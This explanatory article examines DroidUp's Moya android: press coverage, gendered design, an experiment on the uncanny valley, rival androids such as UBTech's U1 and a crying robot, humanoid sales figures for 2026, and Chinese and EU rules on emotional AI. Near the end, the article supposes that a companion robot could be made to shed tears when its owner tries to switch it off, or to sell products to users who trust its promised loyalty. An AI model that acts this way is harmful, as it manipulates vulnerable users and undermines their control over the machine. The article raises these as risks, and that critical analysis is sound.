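eWeek most likely mistook another site's headline for the company's advertising. Its account shares several details with Fan's, including changeable hairstyles and body shape. Both also describe Moya's movements as about 90% human-like, while most reports give 92%. A Chinese reseller or a deleted post could still have used the phrase, but there is no good evidence for eWeek's further claim that DroidUp was advertising Moya in two conflicting ways.

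DroidUp's own funding announcement had put companionship first, so the press did not invent the idea. When Li Qingdu spoke of adult companionship in July, he may have meant only company for adults. DroidUp was most concrete about jobs in public guiding, healthcare and education.

Tangermann's suspicion is understandable because a station guide has no obvious need for warm skin or soft padding, although both have innocent uses in a care home. The same features are familiar from sex dolls. Asia News Network's *Artificial intelligence takes sex toy industry by storm* reports that the manufacturer WMdoll sold AI sex dolls abroad and was preparing a Chinese-language version. It puts China's adult toy market at more than 130 billion yuan in 2023. Someone who knows about such dolls could easily assume that Moya is one, even without finding it eerie.

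### A young woman by default

The Moya shown at DroidUp's launch looked like a young woman, and many people have criticised feminine service machines before. UNESCO's 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could* argued that voice assistants with female voices encourage the idea that women are obliging helpers. In a 2010 paper on "robo-sexism" in Japan, the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argued that roboticists tend to build conventional gender roles into humanoids without much thought.

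Small cues can lead people to apply gender stereotypes to a robot. Friederike Eyssel and Frank Hegel (2012) showed people a picture of a robot's head with either long or short hair. Participants thought the long-haired version was warmer and better suited to stereotypically female work, such as caring for people, and the short-haired one was better suited to technical jobs.

DroidUp would presumably reply that Moya's appearance can be changed. BGR reports that visitors saw several Moyas with slightly different faces and that a male version is planned. The company had also worked on a male android, Xueba 01, before Moya. In principle, a hospital that didn't want a robot resembling a young woman could order one resembling a middle-aged man.

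DroidUp's reply answers the complaint that Moya can only be female, but the choices are conventional. Its "elegant friendliness" for the female version and "composed strength" for the male one resemble the division Eyssel and Hegel found. The default matters because most buyers will see it first and many will keep it. DroidUp could make its reply more convincing by showing an older Moya or offering the friendly manner with the male face.

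### Old news in new months

The press repeatedly reported Moya's launch as news. eWeek dated the January 2026 debut to April, which made the debate about companionship look like a response to a new product. BGR dated the launch to late January 2025, a year too early.

Press coverage of Moya did not really revive in August, and a news search found no new articles about the robot from that month. A search index dates New Atlas's article to 28 August, but the text is from 4 February. The article by Ayaz and colleagues on robots' errors appeared on 3 August, but it was unrelated to any new announcement from DroidUp.

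In France, Olivier published an article on 2 October whose headline calls Moya "légèrement dérangeant" (slightly unsettling). The article drew at least 24 comments, but no new event seems to have prompted it. The web address of its picture shows that the site filed the image in February, when Aruco was already covering the robot for French readers. Reactions to the October article are therefore mostly late reactions to the launch rather than to an improved Moya.

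### What the comments can show

Reports of divided opinion do not show how viewers in general felt, because people choose whether to comment. If only a fifth of viewers found Moya unsettling, but they were four times as likely as the rest to comment, the comments would split evenly. If enthusiasts were more likely to comment, an even split could occur even though a large majority of viewers were uneasy.

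The comments are better evidence of what bothered people. Complaints about the eyes, the skin and the stiff walk fit the mismatch explanation of the uncanny valley. The ghost comparison fits both that explanation and Mori's idea that such figures remind people of the dead. But someone who laughs at a clumsy walk may not feel uneasy.

Many other reactions have little to do with Moya's appearance. Financial News quotes a commenter who wrote that "Science fiction movies are warnings, not instruction manuals", which could apply to almost any robot. The balcony joke depends on imagining an intruder in the bedroom, and the concerns about price and jobs are practical. Suspecting that the video is AI-generated resembles the older theory that uncertainty causes unease, but here the viewer doubts whether the footage is real rather than whether the figure is human.

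Unease about the warm skin is the strangest reaction, because viewers couldn't feel it through a screen and were responding only to a description. SlashGear suggested that the warmth might be the most unsettling thing about Moya, although Mori's example of an unsettlingly cold artificial hand suggests the opposite. Viewers might or might not feel differently after shaking Moya's hand.

### An experiment to separate the causes

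A researcher could test several of these explanations at once by showing one clip of Moya to 800 people who had never heard of it. Each person would watch a randomly chosen version of the clip, then rate how eerie, funny and trustworthy the robot seemed and say what they thought it was for. The versions would differ in four ways.

| What the researcher changes | What the result would show |
|---|---|
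| Eyes left as filmed, or straightened by editing | Whether the squint causes unease |
| Neutral headline, or one with "creepy" in it | Whether press coverage makes people uneasy |
| Warm skin mentioned, or not | Whether the idea of warmth is unsettling |
| Robot introduced as a museum guide, or as a companion | Whether the label creates an expectation of sexual use |

These choices give 16 combinations, with about 50 people in each. Every comparison can still use all 800 people, 400 for each option, which would give the experiment about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists consider small. The researcher could repeat the experiment with a male Moya to find out how much the female body contributes.

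Participants should also write a comment in their own words before answering the questions, and say whether they would have posted it online. Comparing participants who would have posted with the rest would show how far public comments misrepresent viewers as a whole.

A second stage would need the actual robot. In *Uncanny valley for interactive social agents*, Mishra, Ramanathan and colleagues (2022) recorded people interacting with robots and virtual humans, surveyed them, and used software to estimate their emotions from their faces, voices and words. The same method would suit Moya, since people may smile politely at a robot or keep talking to it even if they describe it as creepy. Such software can misread emotions, so the researcher would also need to record simpler behaviour, such as how close people stand to the robot and whether they take its hand when offered.

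## Rival androids and Moya's position by December 2026

UBTech, a Shenzhen company known mainly for factory robots, launched the U1 range of androids on 30 June 2026, five months after DroidUp unveiled Moya. The cheapest full-bodied U1 costs about a seventh of Moya's reported price. It has silicone skin and software for long conversations, but it cannot walk.

### UBTech's U1

The U1 comes in three versions. The Lite costs 119,800 yuan, the Pro 169,800, and the Ultra 880,000 for the female model and 990,000 for the male, according to Gasgoo's *Starting from 119,800 yuan, UBTECH UWORLD U1 full-channel orders exceed 10,000* (2026). UBTech's press release, which AAP carried, calls the Lite a "semi-torso edition" and the other two full-bodied. *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China* (Chang, 2026) reports that staff at the launch said only adults could buy one.

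The female U1 is 168 cm tall and weighs 35.2 kg, so it is only slightly taller and heavier than Moya. The male is 183 cm tall and weighs 42 kg. Both run for two to four hours on a charge, according to Gasgoo's *UBTECH Launches Pre-sales for Full-size Hyper-bionic Humanoid Robot on JD.com*.

CFi.CN's *优必选首获消费级大单 渠道跑通但交付成关键胜负手* (2026), a summary of brokers' research, describes the Pro as a companion that stands in one spot and cannot walk by itself or do housework. The Ultra probably walks, since UBTech calls it "high-dynamic" and a picture caption in Kenney (2026), *Chinese Tech Company Reveals Robot Companions For Sale*, describes a U1 as "walking on stage". But UBTech's publicity is poor evidence of how well it walks, because Kenney also writes that human actors shared the stage with the robots and that UBTech made demonstration scenes with generative AI, including one of a robot frolicking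 on a beach with its owner.

UBTech says the series can reproduce up to 90% of fundamental human movements. Like DroidUp's 92%, this figure means little without an explanation of how it was measured. Most people would count walking as a fundamental movement. UBTech also lists 88 degrees of freedom for the whole series, although a half-body model would normally have fewer than a full-body one.

### What the U1's software is supposed to do

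UBTech claims that the U1 recognises more than 20 emotional states with over 90% accuracy. To score such a test, somebody has to decide what each person was really feeling. Emotions that actors pose on request are much easier to recognise than those of a tired person mumbling at home. The score also depends on the mix of emotions. If users were calm 90% of the time, a program that always answered "calm" would be 90% accurate without being able to tell any emotions apart.

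UBTech says a quick reaction takes 500 milliseconds and the lips stay within 20 milliseconds of the voice. A 20-millisecond gap is shorter than one frame of ordinary video, so viewers should not notice it. The figure doesn't measure whether the lips form the right shapes, which is the harder problem for a silicone mouth.

UBTech also says the robot's slower "deep reasoning" uses models with hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Chang reports that the emotional model runs inside the robot on a Rockchip RK3588 processor and that user data stays on the device. These statements can't both describe the whole system, because even compressed to four bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 50 gigabytes of memory, and the RK3588 supports at most 32. The larger model presumably runs on a remote server, which would fit the press release's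 phrase "minimal cloud dependency" but would mean that some of what a user says has to leave the house.

### The "always loyal" companion

AFP's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) quotes a promise that the robot "will never betray you" and "will love you unconditionally". DroidUp speaks more modestly of warmth and "emotional value".

The promise appeals to people who have been hurt or are tired of being judged, and a robot that never acts resentful may well comfort them. But the robot's behaviour depends on software that UBTech controls. An update could change its personality, and UBTech could introduce a subscription fee and cut off users who don't pay. If the company later wanted to recommend products through the robot, a user who believed the promise would be easy to sell to. Unconditional approval can also be bad for someone who needs to hear that they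 are drinking too much.

In 2026, UBTech plans to donate 100 U1 androids that copy particular people. The company sells the robot only to adults, but the groups it wants to help include children who live apart from one or both parents. A copy of an absent mother might soothe a child for an evening, but it might also make it harder for the child to understand where she is. UBTech has cited no trial that tested this.

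### Thirteen thousand orders, far fewer robots

UBTech opened pre-sales on the shopping site JD.com on 2 June. Buyers paid a refundable deposit of 3,000 yuan before the company announced the price, according to Amazing Shenzhen (2026). At the launch four weeks later, founder Zhou Jian said UBTech had received more than 11,000 orders (TechNode, 2026), while the press release gave the number as 13,361. The figures may come from different days or sales channels.

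If all 13,361 orders were for the Pro, they would be worth about 2.3 billion yuan. The deposits would total only 40 million yuan, even if every customer paid one. These orders are firmer than DroidUp's "intended orders" because customers put down some money, but customers could still cancel once they knew the price.

Deliveries were due to begin on 16 September, according to 证券时报's *优必选U1系列线上线下订单已超1.3万台，将于9月16日开始交付*. On 28 September a reporter looked into rumours that the Pro would be delayed until 30 November. UBTech's shop on JD.com replied that the robot was still on pre-sale and had not shipped. The company said the same morning that it had begun deliveries, in the order customers had booked, according to National Business Daily's *仿生机器人交付延期？优必选回应* (2026). Both answers could be true if the first robots went to customers who had ordered elsewhere, but UBTech did not say how many it had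 delivered.

The first large order UBTech disclosed came on 11 November, from the car dealer Yongda. 金融界's *优必选与永达汽车签约 400台U1 Pro订单金额超6500万元* (2026) reports that Yongda agreed to buy 400 U1 Pros for delivery by the end of the year. At the list price they would cost 67.9 million yuan. Yongda will use them for demonstrations, sales promotion and customer service, so the order shows that a retailer expects demand. That is weaker evidence of demand for companion robots than purchases by 400 households would be.

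CFi.CN reports that 400 robots are 20% to 27% of UBTech's maximum possible deliveries this year, which implies a maximum of roughly 1,500 to 2,000. On that estimate, at least 11,000 of the June orders will still be unfilled in January if nobody cancels. The brokers attribute the limit to a high rejection rate for the skin, an unsettled supply of non-standard motors and a late start at a factory in Guangxi. DroidUp, a much smaller company, would also face the first two problems.

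Two days before the Yongda deal, UBTech agreed a sales partnership with China Telecom for 100,000 robots, according to 21st Century Business Herald's *优必选发力仿生机器人，三天两签渠道大单* (2026). At this year's maximum production rate, making that many U1s would take at least 50 years. The figure is an ambition for now, though the new factory should shorten that time considerably.

### A head, a tear and a seven-year skin

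AheadForm has focused on the face alone, and its Origin M1 is a head without a body. Yuhang Hu, who worked on Emo and the lip-movement research at Columbia University, founded the company in 2024. *This $150,000 Eerily Realistic Humanoid Robot Head Is Making People Uncomfortable* (Spooky, 2026) reports that the Origin M1 has 25 to 42 small, very quiet motors, cameras in its pupils, microphones and speakers. The number of motors presumably depends on the version, and the best one costs around $150,000.

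AheadForm's head alone costs nearly as much as the reported price of a whole Moya. In July it could not yet match its lips to speech or hold a conversation through a language model, though AheadForm was working on both. Hu's laboratory had already shown convincing lip movements in January, so turning that research into a product was taking months. The head's quiet motors are an advantage over Moya's, which click.

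In August, an android in traditional Chinese dress drew crowds at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. iXBT's *Киберпанк уже здесь* (2026) reports that it blinks smoothly and has skin that resists wear and ageing for up to seven years, but does not name the robot's maker. Unlike the Moya in the launch videos, this android has visible mechanical joints and a cyberpunk style.

Nobody can have tested a new skin for seven years, so the figure must come from an accelerated test or an estimate. Engineers often heat a material to speed up its chemical ageing, but repeated stretching needs a separate test. A face that smiles once a minute, eight hours a day, does so about 1.2 million times in seven years, and a machine stretching a sample once a second could match that in two weeks. A flat sample still wouldn't reproduce how skin stretches at the corners of the mouth. If the claim holds up on a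 finished face, it would matter a great deal to DroidUp's customers, who would otherwise have to pay to replace Moya's skin.

The Yansyn-X2, a robot made by the Chinese company Yanxi Technology, can cry. At the Inclusion Conference in Shanghai in September, somebody asked it whether it could, and a few seconds later it made a sad face and shed a single tear, according to PCWPlus' *Túlléptünk egy újabb határt*. Vătu (2026), in *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)*, adds that it can cry during an emotional conversation. The hardware needs little more than a small tank, a pump and a tube to the eye. Choosing the right moment is much harder, and the Shanghai demonstration didn't test this because the robot was responding to a direct request.

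In *Tears improve the accuracy of conveying sadness in robots* (Yasuhara and Takehara, 2026), people viewed computer-made images of robots with neutral or sad faces, with and without tears, and the tears made the sadness easier to recognise. Their earlier paper, *Robots with tears can convey enhanced sadness and elicit support intentions* (2023), found that tears also made people more willing to help. This should worry anyone who buys a companion robot, because a company could program the robot to cry when the user tries to switch it off.

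### Legs or a face

| Robot | Walking | Face | Skin | Price | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moya | Yes, in demonstrations | Smiles, nods, makes eye contact | Heated silicone | About 1.2 million yuan | Orders claimed, no known delivery |
| U1 Pro | No | Lips timed to speech | Silicone | 169,800 yuan | On sale, number delivered unknown |
| U1 Ultra | Probably | As the Pro | Silicone | 880,000–990,000 yuan | Priced, number delivered unknown |
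| Origin M1 | No, head only | 25 to 42 motors | Silicone | Up to about $150,000 | Priced, number delivered unknown |
| Android in Chinese dress | Unknown | Blinks, subtle expressions | Said to last up to seven years | Unknown | Exhibited in August |
| Yansyn-X2 | Unknown | Sheds tears | Unknown | Unknown | Demonstrated in September |

Legs add more to an android's cost than the price of their motors, because they have to support and balance everything above them. Extra face motors make balancing harder because they sit at the top. A 4.6 kg head like Nikola's, 1.6 m above the ankles, would put about 12 newton-metres of extra load on them whenever the body leaned forward by 10°. A robot that stays in one place can have a heavy base to absorb this load, and a power cable if the owner doesn't mind it showing.

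UBTech's female Ultra costs 710,000 yuan more than the Pro, and the male Ultra costs 820,000 yuan more, which brings the Ultra close to Moya's price. The Ultra probably has other improvements besides walking, so the difference is only a rough guide to what walking adds to the price.

Yet legs alone are no longer that expensive. Li Qingdu thought 150,000 yuan a reasonable price for an ordinary humanoid. Adding that to the price of a Pro gives about 320,000 yuan, roughly a quarter of Moya's price. The remaining 880,000 yuan may reflect the difficulty of combining the two, very small production runs, or profit. The Origin M1 suggests that small production runs are the reason, since a head alone costs about six times as much as a complete Pro.

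The standing robot is a serious competitor for most of the jobs DroidUp intends for Moya. Under the earlier assumptions about service life and upkeep, a Pro would cost about 51,000 yuan a year, which is less than a service worker's wage in eastern China. A museum could put a Pro in each of seven rooms for the price of one Moya. Moya would be better at leading visitors between rooms, though a robot on wheels could do that too.

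### What sells in 2026

Sales of humanoids grew very quickly in 2026, although the two main counts for the first half of the year differ. The left-hand column uses data from Counterpoint Research (2026), and the other uses data from Smart Analytics Global, a Californian firm, as reported by GDN Online (2026).

| | Counterpoint | Smart Analytics Global |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments, January to June | Over 22,000 | About 19,100 |
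| AgiBot | About 9,700 | 8,400 |
| Unitree | Over 7,000 | 5,900 |
| Forecast for all of 2026 | Over 50,000 | About 60,000 |

Humanoid robot shipments passed 16,000 in the third quarter and 38,000 for the year so far, according to Counterpoint figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. UBTech rose to third place. Fortune puts shipments for all of 2025 at a little over 13,000.

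The counts also seem to differ on what the robots are used for. According to Counterpoint, entertainment and performance combined with research and training-data production made up more than 60% of first-half shipments, while service and guidance accounted for about 19%, manufacturing 13% and logistics 5%. According to TechNode (2026), industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%. The two could be compatible if "commercial" includes robots that companies hire out to dance at events, which Counterpoint counts as entertainment.

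Most humanoids sold don't look like people. Counterpoint names the small AgiBot X series and Unitree G1 as the main robots used for performance and research, and neither has a human face. Even if UBTech delivered 2,000 U1s this year, they would be about 4% of the shipments Counterpoint expects.

Moya's natural market is service and guidance, which accounted for 19 per cent of 22,000 robots, or about 4,200, in six months. HumanoidMegaHub attributes most of the growth since then to theme parks, shops and public venues. Li was right that customers exist, but they often want a robot that can handle goods as well as talk. Galbot, a Beijing company, says its robots sort medicines in nearly 100 pharmacies, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026).

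### Where Moya stands

Moya's status in December 2026 is uncertain. The last known signs of activity are the June exhibition in Zhangjiang, Li's interview with Yicai in July and a reseller's listing in August. DroidUp has no known buyer, delivery or delivery date for Moya, and no known funding after the February round. It is also unclear whether DroidUp took Moya to the year's two big shows, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July and the World Robot Conference in August.

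This silence may mean that DroidUp has delivered a few robots to customers who want no publicity. The company may also be having the same trouble with skin and motors as UBTech, or it may have put the bare Walker 3 first because that is easier to build and sell.

Counterpoint ranked Leju Robotics fifth in humanoid shipments for the first half of 2026, with 650. DroidUp was not in the top five, so it shipped at most 650 robots of all kinds, unless Counterpoint missed some. To reach 2,000, the bottom of Li's target range for 2026, DroidUp would have needed to ship at least 1,350 in the second half, more than twice as many as in the first.

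Competition for money has also become harder. Unitree listed in Shanghai in August and had revenue of about 1.15 billion yuan in the first half of the year, more than eleven times what DroidUp raised in February. Xinhua counts over 140 humanoid manufacturers in China. A small company can survive in such a market with a speciality, such as Moya's combination of walking and warm skin, but UBTech's Ultra now competes with Moya on walking at a lower price.

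### Rules for machines that act like people

China has rules specifically for AI that imitates people and forms emotional bonds with them. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025. It issued the final Interim Measures with other ministries in April 2026, effective 15 July.

The draft covered services to the public in China that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally through text, images, sound or video. It required providers to:

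- tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and remind them after two hours of continuous use
- watch for signs of dependence or extreme distress, and intervene
- have a person take over if a user talks about suicide
- let users leave easily, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor

A Moya that keeps a care home resident company would very probably fall under the definition, which doesn't mention bodies but covers sound, including a robot's speech. A Moya that only gives directions in a bank probably would not, because it forms no emotional relationship. DroidUp therefore takes on more legal duties as it moves from guiding towards companionship.

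The two-hour reminder suits a robot less well than a phone app, because an app can show it on the screen, while Moya would have to interrupt the conversation to say it aloud. The draft also barred services that imitate an older user's relatives, which would rule out one obvious use of UBTech's face-copying technology and of Moya's changeable face.

Standards for the hardware are less developed. In February 2026 a technical committee under China's industry ministry published a framework for humanoid standards, with safety and ethics as one of six parts. It lists the standards the industry should write, so a robot can't pass or fail it. An older international standard, ISO 13482, covers hazards in personal care robots, such as instability and hot surfaces. It fits Moya's work in a care home fairly well, but compliance is voluntary unless a law or customer requires it. DroidUp has not announced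 that Moya complies.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with one. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed other parts of the Act. It would apply to DroidUp only if the company supplied Moya to the EU market, and no such sale is known.

The Act makes an exception where it is obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are dealing with an AI. Moya's stiff walk might make this obvious today, so a more convincing Moya would need a clearer notice. The duty covers only AI, so if a hidden operator spoke through the robot, Article 50 would not require anyone to tell visitors that they were talking to a person rather than a machine.

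Since February 2025, a stricter rule in the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions from their faces or voices in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. This could affect one of DroidUp's target markets, because the company says a fully biomimetic robot must detect emotion in others. DroidUp would have to switch that ability off to put Moya in a European classroom.
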